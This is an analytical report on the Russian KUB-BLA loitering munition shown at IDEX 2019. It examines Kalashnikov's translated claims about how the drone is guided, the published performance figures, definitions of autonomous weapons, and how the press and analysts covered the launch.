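# The KUB-BLA loitering munition at IDEX 2019: what Kalashnikov claimed and how the claims were received

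## The maker and the type of weapon before February 2019

The KUB-BLA is a small Russian drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on its target. ZALA Aero, Kalashnikov's drone-making arm, unveiled it on 17 February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, as Aviation Today reported. In one sentence of its press release, the company offered buyers two ways to direct the drone, by coordinates that a person enters or by an image, but it did not specify who or what picks the target out of the image. Some readers later took this as a claim about artificial intelligence (AI), which would mean that Kalashnikov had advertised a weapon that could select what to destroy. The plainer reading is that a soldier aims the drone through a camera.

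### ZALA Aero, Kalashnikov and Rostec

Aleksandr Zakharov founded ZALA Aero in 2003 in Izhevsk, a Russian city with a long history of gun-making. For about its first fifteen years, the company was known for surveillance drones. Its first production drone went to the Interior Ministry in 2006, and the gas company Gazprom hired it to monitor more than 2,000 kilometres of pipeline. Romanovskiy (2023), in *Who, How and Where Buys Components for the Deadliest Suicide Drones*, also lists the emergencies ministry among its customers and the search for missing people among the uses it advertised. ZALA designed its own autopilots, airframes, catapults and communications equipment, which is most of what a small attack drone needs apart from the warhead.

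Kalashnikov was formed in 2013 by the merger of two Izhevsk arms factories, according to TASS's *Private purchase of 49% in Kalashnikov Concern approved*. It was part of Rostec, a state corporation that dates from 2007 and comprises more than 700 organisations, including the carmaker AVTOVAZ and Russian Helicopters. According to Rostec, ZALA joined Kalashnikov in January 2015. Kalashnikov announced the purchase of a 51% stake the following month at IDEX, along with the purchase of a boatyard. Its chief executive, Aleksey Krivoruchko, said the main product would be "intelligence-gathering pilotless airplanes, helicopters and aerostats" (Defense News, 2015). ZALA exhibited a portable surveillance drone at the same fair, as Army Recognition's *ZALA at IDEX 2015* (2015) shows. In 2016 Krivoruchko confirmed that the Russian Defence Ministry had ordered reconnaissance drones from the group, according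 to Air Recognition's *Russia purchases batch of reconnaissance UAVs from Kalashnikov Group*. An armed drone was therefore a departure from the surveillance business that Kalashnikov had said it was buying.

In its 2019 press release Rostec called Kalashnikov "part of Rostec", which was true only in a loose sense, because Rostec held a minority stake. A year earlier it had sold 26% of Kalashnikov to Krivoruchko and his company Transkomplektholding. The sale left private investors with 75% minus one share and Rostec with 25% plus one share, according to Rostec's *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018). Such a blocking minority lets its owner stop major decisions but not impose them. *Russian makers of Kalashnikov rifle create ‘suicide’ drone* (2019), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Independent, was therefore out of date in giving Rostec a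 controlling stake. Through Kalashnikov, Rostec's interest in ZALA came to about 13%, though the state's influence over an arms maker hardly depends on shareholdings alone. ZALA's ownership also changed later, and by June 2023, Romanovskiy found, Zakharov held 50.85% of its main legal entity and Kalashnikov the rest.

### IDEX

The International Defence Exhibition and Conference (IDEX) has taken place in Abu Dhabi every two years since 1993, with the support of the UAE Ministry of Defence. Sellers go there to meet government delegations hosted by the UAE Armed Forces. According to IDEX, these include defence ministers, chiefs of staff and army representatives. In 2019 the fair drew 1,310 exhibiting companies, according to NRI Digital's *The briefing on IDEX 2019*. ADNEC Group (2019), which owns the venue, counted some 124,370 visitors and 1,213 media representatives. It valued the deals that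 the UAE Armed Forces signed during the five days at AED 20 billion, or about $5.5 billion, and reported that 65% of them went to foreign companies.

The UAE was already a customer of Russian firms. On the opening day it announced a contract worth about AED 46 million with a Russian company for maintenance and spare parts for the Pantsir, a Russian air-defence system (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2019). The largest deal announced that day, for American Patriot missiles, was worth almost thirty times as much. A press release at such an event is meant to sell to officials with budgets, but it also reaches a thousand journalists who can do little to check it on the spot.

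### What a loitering munition is

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can fly over an area for some time before it dives on a target. The press often calls it a kamikaze or suicide drone. Its role falls between those of a missile and a reusable armed drone.

The operator of a cruise missile normally has to know where the target is before launch. The missile's engine and small wings suit fast, long-distance flight and leave it little ability to circle and search. A loitering munition is slower and usually has a shorter range, but its operator can launch it before finding a target, switch targets during the flight, or call off the attack. A reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-1 Predator can also wait and watch, for about a day, but it weighs a tonne, fires missiles from a distance and flies home, and it costs too much to throw away. A loitering munition is itself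 the ammunition, so its engine has to last for only one flight, and armies can send it where they would hesitate to risk a Predator.

The line between loitering munitions and other attack drones is blurry. A drone that flies straight to a map position and explodes there never loiters, and specialists often call it a one-way attack drone. Newspapers use "suicide drone" for both. The part of Kalashnikov's sentence about coordinates, taken alone, describes this simpler kind of flight.

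Armies first wanted loitering munitions to attack radars. The crews of mobile anti-aircraft missiles could switch their radar on briefly and then move, so a pilot who came to attack them often found nothing to shoot at. A drone circling overhead could wait for the radar signal. Israel Aircraft Industries developed the Harpy for this job in the 1980s. Northrop developed the Tacit Rainbow for the US Air Force, a $4 billion programme that was cancelled in 1991, according to Aviation Today. The Harpy's seeker detects radar emissions and steers the drone towards their source, without needing anyone on the ground to confirm the target. This was feasible with the electronics of the time because few other objects give off a signal like that of a working radar. Trucks have no such distinctive signal, so designers turned to cameras to attack them, which meant that a person or a machine had to interpret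 the picture.

Most later models relied on a human operator. The Israeli Harop, which is related to the Harpy and has a camera and a radio link, struck a bus carrying Armenian soldiers during the 2016 fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. Smaller weapons also had operators, among them the American Switchblade, which fits in a backpack, and the Israeli Hero series. The Independent noted that export controls limited US and Israeli models to a small group of close allies.

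Islamic State fighters had meanwhile made their own versions of the weapon by fixing explosives to shop-bought drones, which they detonated on advancing troops in the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. In 2018, a year before Kalashnikov took its own version to market, more than a dozen crude drones with explosives and satellite navigation attacked Russia's Hmeimim air base in Syria. The Independent described the attack as the biggest of its kind up to then.

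### Four ways to aim at a truck

Much of the disagreement over Kalashnikov's sentence is about how a drone finds its target, and an example can separate the possibilities. Suppose a scout reports a truck parked beside a road 20 kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs twelve minutes to get there. Five minutes into the flight, the truck drives off at 50 km/h, so it is almost six kilometres down the road when the drone arrives.

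Under coordinate guidance, a person enters the truck's map position and the drone steers to that point, usually by satellite navigation. It hits the truck if the scout got the position right and the truck hasn't moved. If the truck has moved, as in this example, the drone hits the empty verge or whatever is now parked there. The method is cheap because it needs no camera or video link, and it suits fixed targets such as depots and air bases. The attackers at Hmeimim presumably used it.

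With live video, the drone's camera sends pictures to an operator, who sees that the verge is empty, searches along the road, finds the truck and steers the drone into it. The operator may also notice that it is the wrong truck, or that civilians have gathered round it, and call off the attack. This depends on a radio link, which hills can block and an enemy can jam.

With target lock, the operator still has to find the truck and mark it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the picture from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course to keep it centred. If the truck accelerates away, the drone follows, and it can keep following if the link fails. But the software needs no information about what a truck is, and the lock may break or slide onto something else when the truck passes under a bridge or behind trees. ZALA's later weapon, the Lancet, seems to work roughly this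 way. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention, NACP (2024), describes a camera that helps the drone track its target and an attack that follows the operator's command.

Target recognition is a different kind of function, in which software sorts what the camera sees into kinds of object, such as truck, tank or car. Engineers train the software on many labelled pictures. A drone with such software could in principle search the road and find a truck with no link. The software could not establish that this was the truck the scout had reported, or who was riding in it, and it might classify a wreck or a decoy as a real truck. Designers decide separately whether the software then draws a box on the operator's screen and waits, or starts the dive.

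A company could truthfully write that an image guides its drone if it meant live video, target lock, target recognition or a comparison of the view below with a photograph loaded before launch. Setting "image" beside "coordinates" does not narrow the meaning much. TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker working on new loitering munition* describes the Lancet as targeting by coordinates, by optoelectronics (cameras and similar sensors) and by a combination of the two. Those labels identify the source of the guidance data but not who or what selects the target.

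### The "select and engage" test

Whether any of these methods makes a drone an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and governments have not agreed on one. A United Nations working group was due to discuss the subject again on 25–29 March 2019, five weeks after the fair opened. In 2026 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the term as unsettled. The US Defense Department's definition is widely used in public debate. It does not bind a Russian company, but it is precise enough to use as a standard.

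The Department of Defense directive in force in February 2019, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Selecting means determining that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, is the one to attack, and engaging means attacking it. The department dropped the word "human" in 2023 but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, still defined an operator as a person, so the test stayed the same. Another revision may follow, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*) that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

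Homing on a target is not enough to meet the test. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Such a weapon may track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and steer itself into the chosen one, as long as a person decides what to attack. Coordinate guidance and target lock both count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. A drone that an operator steers by hand until it hits may fall outside the directive, because the directive exempts manually guided munitions.

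When a weapon has target recognition, either a person or the software can select the target. If the software boxes a truck on the screen and the operator orders the attack, the operator has selected it. But if the drone dives on the first truck its software finds, the software has selected it, even though a person set it to look for trucks. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) explicitly counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank.

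By this test the Harpy, which has no camera and uses 1980s electronics, is arguably an autonomous weapon, as Just Security observes. A far more modern drone with target lock is not. AI in the present sense of the word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a weapon autonomous. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but the 2012 directive required many of them to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

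The word "can" in the definition is harder to interpret. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security infers that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its users choose to let it act alone. Read literally, however, the definition depends only on capacity, so the Altius might meet it whatever its users' orders were. Both capacity and orders are hard to judge at an arms fair, where visitors can see neither a drone's software nor the orders under which soldiers would use it.

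## What Kalashnikov showed and claimed in Abu Dhabi

Kalashnikov presented the KUB-BLA on the opening day of IDEX, Sunday 17 February 2019, with a press release, a promotional video and a model on its stand. The English release appeared on Rostec's website, and MENA Defense's *Kalashnikov Concern created KYB-UAV* (2019) carries the same text under that day's date. The company announced "new intellectual weapons" and a "high-precision unmanned attack complex". These phrases are literal translations of the Russian terms for a smart weapon and a weapon system. The translator misspelt "exhibition" and "Abu Dhabi", and quoted Sergey Chemezov, Rostec's chief executive, as promising a weapon that works at low and high "attitudes" instead of altitudes. The carelessness matters because readers later relied heavily on one phrase of this translation.

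In its English release, Kalashnikov wrote only that the drone "delivers special load" to a target, without saying that the drone destroys itself. This came just after a sentence about drones that carry guided munitions, so a reader might have pictured an aircraft that drops a bomb and flies home. For *Russia's Kalashnikov unveils kamikaze drone*, Bodner (2019) asked the company how the drone delivers its payload but got no answer before publication. Bodner took from Russian media the explanation that it detonates itself near the target.

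Bodner and Defense One's *Will Kalashnikov's New Drone Be the AK-47 of Indirect Fire?* both describe the object on the stand as a half-scale model. Based on the dimensions in the release, it was about 60 cm by 48 cm and 8 cm thick. It need not have contained a motor, battery, camera or charge, so visitors could learn little from it beyond the shape of the airframe.

### The published figures

Kalashnikov gave a speed of 80 to 130 km/h, a flight time of 30 minutes, a payload of 3 kg and dimensions of 1210 x 950 x 165 mm.

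The company did not label the dimensions, and outlets have disagreed ever since about which one is the wingspan, though none of the company's other claims depend on it. The Popular Mechanics article that makes up most of RNT Foundation's *Russian Jam/Spoof-proof Kamikaze Drones?* (2019) gives a width of 47 inches and a length of 37, which makes 1,210 mm the wingspan. Novichkov's *ZALA Aero develops naval version of KUB-UAV* and Military Review's *Drone kamikaze from the Kalashnikov concern*, a translated Russian article, instead give a length of 1,210 mm and a wingspan of 950 mm.

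The payload figure caused more confusion, because many reports treated it as a weight of explosives. The Washington Post's article, reprinted as Portland Press Herald's *AK-47 manufacturer unveils new product* (2019), attributed the figure "six pounds of explosives" to the news release. Defense Daily's *The Russian KUB-BLA drone* rounded up to an "explosive payload of 7 pounds", and Defense One wrote of a 3-kilogram warhead. Athlon Outdoors' *Kalashnikov Concern Unveils, Tests KUB-BLA Kamikaze Drone* gave the same 6.6 pounds as the weight of the entire drone. The reporters had some excuse, because a second English translation of Chemezov's remarks was circulating that had "the explosive" where the Rostec text has "the shell". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kalashnikov unveils 'suicide drone' at IDEX 2019 expo* (2019) quoted that version the day after the unveiling.

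The 3 kg payload is not all explosive, though, because a warhead also has a casing and a fuze. It may also include the camera, since "load" in the release covers both what the drone delivers and what guides it. Even if only half of the payload were warhead, the KUB-BLA would carry 1.5 kg, which is fairly heavy for its class. Military Review puts the whole of the Israeli Hero-30 at 3 kg, about a third of it warhead. Kalashnikov did not publish the KUB-BLA's total weight. Military Review reports that unnamed experts guessed no more than 10 to 15 kg, based on the video, the photographs and the stated payload.

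### How far it could fly

Kalashnikov's release gave no range, but ranges soon appeared in the press. The Post described the drone exploding on a target 40 miles away, and Tangermann's *The Maker of AK-47 Rifles Just Unveiled a “Suicide Drone”* repeated the figure as a maximum. Defense One wrote that the company claimed "more than 40 kilometers". Both numbers follow from the published speeds, since a drone that does not come back can spend its whole flight going outward. Half an hour at 130 km/h is 65 km, or 40 miles, and half an hour at 80 km/h is 40 km.

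Those distances hold only in still air. The stated speeds are presumably relative to the air, so a headwind reduces the drone's speed over the ground. In a headwind of 36 km/h, a fresh breeze, a drone flying at 80 km/h moves over the ground at 44 km/h and covers 22 km in half an hour. The wind also reduces the time left for loitering. Over a target 20 km away, the drone can loiter for the following times.

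| Airspeed | Reach in still air | Reach against a 36 km/h wind | Time left over a target at 20 km, still air | Time left, same wind on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 40 km | 22 km | 15 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| 130 km/h | 65 km | 47 km | about 21 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The lower row is probably too generous, because Kalashnikov gave one flight time for the whole range of speeds, and an aircraft's endurance varies with its speed. At high speed, drag grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Going from 80 to 130 km/h could therefore take up to four times the power. If the battery lasts 30 minutes at 80 km/h, it might in the worst case last only seven at 130 km/h, enough for about 15 km. The actual increase in power would be smaller, because at low speed a good part of the power goes into holding the aircraft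 up, and that part shrinks as it flies faster.

The better estimate of the range Kalashnikov was offering is 40 km, based on 30 minutes at 80 km/h, and 65 km is a ceiling. Chemezov did pair the 30 minutes with 130 km/h, but a drone that could fly for half an hour at that speed ought to stay up longer at 80 km/h, and the company would have been understating its endurance. Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its ‘suicide drone’ in the MENA region* also points to the lower figure, since it lists 80 km/h as the typical airspeed and 130 km/h as the maximum.

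The difference in speed matters against moving targets. If the truck parked 20 km away again drives off at 50 km/h five minutes after launch, a drone flying at 80 km/h reaches the parking spot after 15 minutes. By then the truck is more than 8 km down the road, and the drone gains on it at only 30 km/h. The drone would need almost 17 more minutes to catch up but has only 15 minutes of flight time left. At 130 km/h, it would catch the truck about 12 minutes after launch, if the battery lasted that long.

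Defence Blog also gives an "operational range" of 7 km, without explanation. This can't be the flying distance if the other figures are right, since the drone would cover 7 km in about five minutes at its lowest speed. It might be the range of the radio link. If so, a soldier could watch live pictures only from targets within 7 km, and beyond that the drone would have to follow the instructions it already had.

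Kalashnikov's release did not give the radio range, the price, the type of sensor or any measure of accuracy. Armies usually state accuracy as a circular error probable, the radius around the aiming point within which half the weapons land. This is one of the most important figures for a small warhead, because a 3 kg charge that explodes 15 metres from an armoured vehicle may do it little harm. Without it, a buyer could not assess the claim of "high accuracy".

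Kalashnikov also said nothing about jamming, although satellite navigation and video links can both be jammed. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation, reposted the Popular Mechanics article under the heading "Jam/Spoof-proof?" Its blog editor reasoned that a drone guided by an image would not depend on satellite signals. Kalashnikov did not claim this; the editor inferred it from the sentence about targeting.

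### What Chemezov and the sales staff added

Most of the strong language in the release comes from Chemezov, who called the weapon a step towards a "completely new conduct of operations" and, in the next sentence, said Russia was at the forefront of the countries that make such weapons. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a kind of weapon that several countries already build is not completely new. Military Review, a sympathetic outlet, described the KUB-BLA as the first of its kind for Russia and credited the United States and Israel with decades of earlier work.

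Chemezov also said that the drone reaches its target regardless of terrain and "whether the target is concealed or not". Military Review took this to mean a target behind a hill or in a ravine, and in that sense the claim is reasonable, because a gunner on the ground needs a clear line to the target, whereas a drone comes from above. A target may also be concealed under trees or a camouflage net. Coordinate guidance would still work in that case if somebody had already located the target, but image guidance would not, because an ordinary camera cannot see through a net. Defense Daily quoted the looser translation, in which the explosive arrives "regardless of how well hidden it is", and that version can't be true of a weapon that has to find its target by camera.

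Chemezov said the drone was "very hard to combat" with traditional air-defence systems, but he cited no trial against an air-defence unit. Some difficulty is to be expected, because a metre-wide aircraft flying low gives a weak radar echo and radar operators looking for jets often filter out slow objects. A missile that can bring the drone down may also cost far more than the drone. But at 80 km/h it is slow enough for a machine gunner to hit if he sees it in time, and Chemezov's claim about "traditional" systems doesn't cover jammers, the obvious defence against a small drone.

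The remaining selling points were covert launch, noiselessness and ease of use, which also appear in the text Military.com ran with the promotional video, *New Russian UCAS Precisely Hits Ground Targets*. According to Military Review, the drone takes off from a catapult, which gives off none of the smoke and flash of a rocket, so its launch is plausibly more covert than a rocket's. Novichkov reports that the drone has an electric motor, which is much quieter than a petrol engine. The claim of noiselessness is therefore plausible as a comparison with louder weapons, but it is an exaggeration if taken literally, because a propeller still makes a noise.

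Kalashnikov's representatives at the fair went further than the release. They told the Post that the drone would be faster and more accurate than the devices terrorists had improvised, with a longer range and twice the explosive charge. One of them, who asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak to the media, said it would be "very cheap", unlike American and Israeli models, and that the target market was "smaller armies", but declined to name a price. The claim about cost, which strongly shaped the coverage, therefore goes back to this unnamed employee. Shephard Media's *Rostec touts the KUB-BLA loitering weapon for the Russian MoD* reports that an official named Abramov spoke on the record about Rostec's hopes for export orders and also called the system low-cost. Abramov was more specific about its purpose, which was to destroy small ground targets such as lightly armed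 combat vehicles and semi-hardened shelters, a modest list that suits a charge of this size.

Very little of this could be tested in February 2019, but a journalist could do the calculations above and compare the results with similar weapons. Military Review notes that the Hero-30 also flies for half an hour and reaches 40 km. At the same fair, a Ukrainian company showed the RAM UAV, which had a 3 kg warhead, a take-off weight of 8 kg and a flight distance of 30 km. Carrying 3 kg for 40 km was unremarkable by comparison, and ZALA had been building small aircraft for well over a decade, so the basic performance figures were credible even without a demonstration.

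The claims about accuracy, noise and air defences could be checked only by a flight, and the price only by a quotation. To judge the claim that the KUB-BLA had been "successfully tested" and was ready for use, a reader needed to know who had run the tests, where, how often and against what, and Kalashnikov supplied none of these details. A manufacturer's own trials can be genuine and still fall well short of what an army demands before it accepts a weapon. Four days after the unveiling, Fighter Sweep's *Kalashnikov unveils new ‘kamikaze drone’ they claim is already being used* (2019) went further than Kalashnikov's release, and its full headline identified the Russian military as the user. The release had said that the weapon was ready for use but had not mentioned whether it was in service.

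### By coordinates or by an image

The sentence about targeting exists in at least three English versions. In the release on Rostec's site, the drone delivers its load to target coordinates set manually "or to the image from the guidance target load". The text with the promotional video reads, "The target coordinates are specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image." Defence Blog printed the same words and credited them to a company statement. In a third version, from The National Interest's *The Company That Makes the AK-47 Is Now Building Suicide Drones* (2019), the coordinates are "set manually or in the image from the guidance system". Task & Purpose republished that article as *The company behind the AK-47 just unveiled a new kamikaze drone*.

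Kalashnikov also put out a Russian release on 17 February, and the third form looks like a fairly literal translation of it. "In the image" makes little sense in English. The "in" probably translates the Russian preposition *po*, which here would mean "by" or "according to". If so, the Russian means roughly that the drone brings its special load to target coordinates set by hand or by the image from the guidance payload. The two English texts differ because their translators attached "by the image" to different parts of this loose sentence. The version with the video attaches it to the setting of the coordinates, while the version on Rostec's site attaches it to the delivery of the load, so that the image becomes a second kind of destination.

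A "guidance target load" is a guidance payload, in all likelihood a camera. Russian drone makers call a payload *tselevaya nagruzka*, literally "target load", and the Rostec text itself describes ZALA as a maker of "unique target loads", meaning the cameras and other equipment that its surveillance drones carry. *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, from the American think tank CSIS, interprets the term the same way and inserts "the sensor" before "payload" when it quotes the sentence. There are three possible readings of what happens to the camera's image next.

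On the simplest reading, the image is live video that an operator uses to steer the drone or set a target lock, so a person selects the target. This fits the version on Rostec's site well, since a drone that flies "to the image" most naturally flies to what its camera shows. It also makes the missing radio range important, since live video needs a radio link.

A second possibility is that the drone uses the image to calculate coordinates, then flies to them as if someone had typed them in. The version with the video describes this method, since it says the image yields "target coordinates". If the camera is at height *h* and looks down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, an object in the centre of the picture lies at a horizontal distance of *h* / tan *θ* on level ground. From 300 metres up and at 30 degrees, that is about 520 metres. An error of one degree in the angle shifts the result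 by some 20 metres, which is a lot for a small warhead, so the drone would do better to repeat the calculation as it closed in.

On this second reading, whoever or whatever marks the object in the picture selects the target. Ordinarily an operator would click on it, but the company did not mention an operator, and software that recognised vehicles could also pass on their coordinates. The word "acquired" may also have misled some readers, since soldiers speak of acquiring a target when they detect it, but this sentence refers to acquiring coordinates. Kalashnikov also did not specify that the camera and the warhead fly on the same aircraft. The picture could come from one of ZALA's surveillance drones, in which case the KUB-BLA would not need its own camera.

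The third reading comes from Popular Mechanics, which reported that the drone can attack "based on an image uploaded to the control system". If so, the magazine said, operators could choose a picture of an M-ATV, an American armoured truck, and the drone would look for similar vehicles on the battlefield. Athlon Outdoors also reported that a target image could be uploaded, citing a Kalashnikov release. On this reading, a person chooses the type of vehicle and the software chooses the individual one, so by the Pentagon's test the software selects the target. If the picture showed one particular building, however, a person would have selected the target and the drone would only be matching the picture to the view below it.

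Neither English version contains the word "uploaded" or anything like it. In both, the image comes from the drone's payload, whereas on the third reading someone has to load it into the drone beforehand. That reading most likely comes from a misunderstanding of the Russian, in which "set" can seem to apply to the image as well as the coordinates, as if a person entered both.

Military Review reached a similar conclusion from a different description. It reported that someone enters the coordinates before launch, or else the drone can "independently find the target" with the targeting load on board. The article doesn't mention an uploaded picture, and it correctly places the source of the image on the drone. But the writer added "independently." The article was translated from Russian, so bad English was not the only source of the ambiguity. A Russian writer could also take a camera on board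 to mean that the drone chooses its own target.

The wording supports one of the first two readings, but it is hard to tell which. In practice they may describe the same equipment, with an operator who watches the video and clicks on a truck, and a computer that turns the click into a position. The strongest hint that a person chooses the target is that Kalashnikov did not advertise autonomy. The Turkish firm STM brought its ALPAGU Block II loitering munition to the same fair and advertised its artificial intelligence and autonomous control, according to Military Review. Kalashnikov was selling to the same buyers and had every reason to boast, but it claimed only "intellectual weapons" or, in the text with the video, "smart weapon", a label arms makers had applied to guided bombs for decades.

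## How the press and analysts reacted in early 2019

Most trade journalists had little besides the press release to work from, and in the first days they mainly repeated it. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Kalashnikov demonstrated KUB-BLA at IDEX 2019* (2019) reprints the release, including its mistakes. Defense Mirror's *Self exploding Kalashnikov Drone Unveiled At IDEX 2019* gives little more than the speed, the payload, the flight time and a company statement that the drone "has passed trials and is ready for use".

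Bodner guessed from the 3 kg payload that the drone was "something akin to a flying grenade", in a Defense News report that UNDEF's *Rusia presenta su drone aéreo “Kamikaze”* reprints. On 18 February David Axe of The National Interest called it a "small, slow and presumably inexpensive cruise missile". The descriptions are compatible, since Bodner was describing the explosion and Axe the way the drone flies, though a 3 kg payload is closer to a mortar bomb than to a hand grenade. Axe also thought that the KUB-BLA might attack air defences, as the Israeli Harpy does, and that a buyer could launch dozens at once. This was a guess from a general resemblance. Kalashnikov had not mentioned a sensor that detects radar, and without one the drone could attack a radar only if someone had already located it or could see it through the camera. Axe acknowledged that it was unclear whether the Russian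 air force had asked for the weapon.

*Kalashnikov unveils new kamikaze drone, already being used by Russian military*, published by the American military news site SOFREP, was much surer about the Russian forces. Stavros Atlamazoglou attributed the claim to Kalashnikov representatives, who supposedly said that the Russian military had tested the drone and that front-line units already had some. Fighter Sweep ran the same text on 21 February but added "they claim" to the headline. Kalashnikov had written in its release only that the weapon was tested and ready. Someone at the stand may have told Atlamazoglou more, but he named neither the representatives nor a unit, and he gave the drone an eight-pound warhead when the published payload was 6.6 pounds. Russian coverage also makes the claim less likely, since Russian outlets had good reason to mention front-line use if it had begun. A week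 after the unveiling, the state channel Russia-24 was still calling the drone ready for service, and Military Review was questioning whether the Russian armed forces would want it at all.

### The Washington Post report

Liz Sly, the Washington Post's Beirut bureau chief, set the tone for the coverage with an article on 23 February. She had photographed the model in Abu Dhabi. Her article, which The Independent reprinted, compared the drone with the AK-47, the Soviet assault rifle that made Kalashnikov's name, and suggested that it might "similarly revolutionise war" by making advanced drones cheap and common. Sly wrote that the rifle had become the weapon of choice for insurgents in Latin America, Africa and Asia because it was cheap and easy to use, and that the company was promising the same of the drone. The unnamed employee had promised her a "very cheap" drone for "smaller armies",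 and she concluded that it would bypass the export controls with which the United States and its allies try to keep armed drones from their enemies.

Nicholas Grossman, who taught international relations at the University of Illinois and had written *Drones and Terrorism*, told Sly, "I think of it as democratising smart bombs," a phrase that other outlets picked up. Hitting a particular vehicle from the air had usually required aircraft, guided bombs and trained pilots. A cheap guided drone would replace some of that, so Grossman expected the gap between the most advanced militaries and smaller ones to shrink. He also thought that only some of the US military's smartest bombs would match the drone's accuracy. That went beyond the evidence, because Kalashnikov had published no accuracy figure, but his argument about the gap does not depend on it, since even a much less accurate drone could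 give a small army a capability it lacked.

Grossman expected the spread of such drones to intensify work on countermeasures, and said the drones were "not something that can't be countered". But he saw the recent closure of airports in London, Dublin, New York and Dubai after drones appeared nearby as a sign that Western governments were unprepared. He was also nervous about releasing these capabilities "without knowing where it will lead".

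Nick Waters, a former British army officer and drone expert, doubted that terrorists would buy the weapon. He thought they were more likely to keep attaching homemade bombs to shop-bought drones. The attack on the Hmeimim base supports his view, since the attackers used crude devices and had no help from an arms maker. Buying a drone from a shop also avoids dealing with a government that might refuse the sale. Waters's view does not really contradict Grossman's, because Grossman was talking mostly about armies.

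A terrorist group could capture the weapon instead of buying it, however. In *Russia Introduces the AK-47 of Drones, and It Could Change Warfare Forever*, the Western Journal, a conservative American site, recalls that Islamic State captured more than 2,000 American-made Humvees from the Iraqi army in 2014, and asks what would have happened if they had been KUB-BLAs. This is a fair objection to Waters, but it assumes that a vulnerable army has already bought the drones in large numbers, and in February 2019 Kalashnikov had not announced any sales.

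### How the low price became a fact

Newspapers including the Portland Press Herald and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reprinted Sly's article, and as the story spread, reports stated more firmly that the drone was cheap. Axe had written "presumably inexpensive", and Sly's only source for the low price was the unnamed employee. The South China Morning Post put the claim in its headline, *Kalashnikov, maker of the iconic AK-47, unveils cheap kamikaze drone*. Two days after Sly's article, Carbone (2019) reported for Fox News, in *Kalashnikov unveils new kamikaze 'suicide' drone*, that the company's statement listed "affordability" among the drone's advantages. The other advantages match those that The National Interest had quoted from Kalashnikov a week earlier, but the earlier list did not include cost. Carbone also attributed the comparison to the AK-47 to the manufacturer, but it is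 missing from the English release and probably came from Sly's article. Tangermann wrote without attribution that the drone would sell at a relatively low price.

One outlet, Russia Beyond, a Russian state-funded publication aimed at foreigners, did print a figure. Litôvkin's article there quoted an unnamed source in the Russian arms industry who put the KUB-BLA's production cost at about $100. This is hard to believe, because $100 would hardly pay for the battery and camera, let alone a warhead. Axe had given a reported price of around $70,000 for a Harpy, although that is a far larger machine.

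The Times of London asked Justin Bronk, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, about the drone. His remarks were calmer than the title of RUSI's *Kalashnikov drone will put flying smart-bomb in hands of militias* (2019). Bronk said that Israeli drones had up to six times the endurance of the Kalashnikov model, but that the Russian drone would be more reliable than jihadists' makeshift devices and carry a bigger warhead. Six times the KUB-BLA's endurance is three hours, which probably only much larger weapons can achieve. The small Israeli Hero-30 also flies for half an hour, so the KUB-BLA was not behind for its size. Bronk's expectation of reliability was reasonable given ZALA's experience, but he was predicting the performance of an aircraft that Kalashnikov had not flown at the fair.

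### The reaction in Russia

The Russian writer at Military Review was amused by the American excitement. He called the Post's article a "laudatory ode" and found it hard to see what was revolutionary about the drone. But his view on price was close to Sly's, and he had no more evidence for the price than Sly did. He expected the KUB-BLA to be more cost-effective than American and Israeli models, and thought a low price could attract a wide range of customers, as it had for the Kalashnikov rifle.

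Russia-24 broadcast a one-minute report on 24 February, available in English as MEMRI's *Russia Unveils New "Kamikaze Drone" That Blows Itself Up by Target* (2019). MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign media, included "Stealthy Autonomous Flight" in the full headline, which could suggest that the drone makes its own decisions. The presenter said, "The autonomous flight lasts up to 30 minutes." This is the flight time from the press release, and "autonomous" here means only that the drone can stay up that long on its own power. MEMRI's summary paraphrases it as the time the drone can fly. Spanish has the same usage. UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, gives the KUB-BLA "una autonomía de 30 minutos", meaning half an hour's endurance. The presenter did not mention how the drone finds or chooses a target.

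### A forecast of spread to Venezuela, Syria and North Korea

The most alarming forecast came in April from Brett Velicovich, whom Defense One's *Author Archive* identifies as a former intelligence analyst with the US Army's Delta Force. In the Defense One commentary that asked whether the drone would be "the AK-47 of Indirect Fire", he wrote that he would not be surprised to see the drones in Nicolás Maduro's Venezuela, Bashar al-Assad's Syria and Kim Jong Un's North Korea. He also imagined them in Mogadishu, where the Islamist group al-Shabaab would no longer have to get a suicide bomber past a checkpoint.

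Velicovich cited no order or negotiation. He based his guess on Kalashnikov's record with the rifle, its wish for wide sales and his belief that Russia did not share American scruples about exports. The guess was sensible for Syria and Venezuela, which had long bought Russian arms. Sales to North Korea were less likely, because Russia had voted for the United Nations embargo on selling weapons to it. A group like al-Shabaab would probably have to steal the drones or get them from a government that had bought them.

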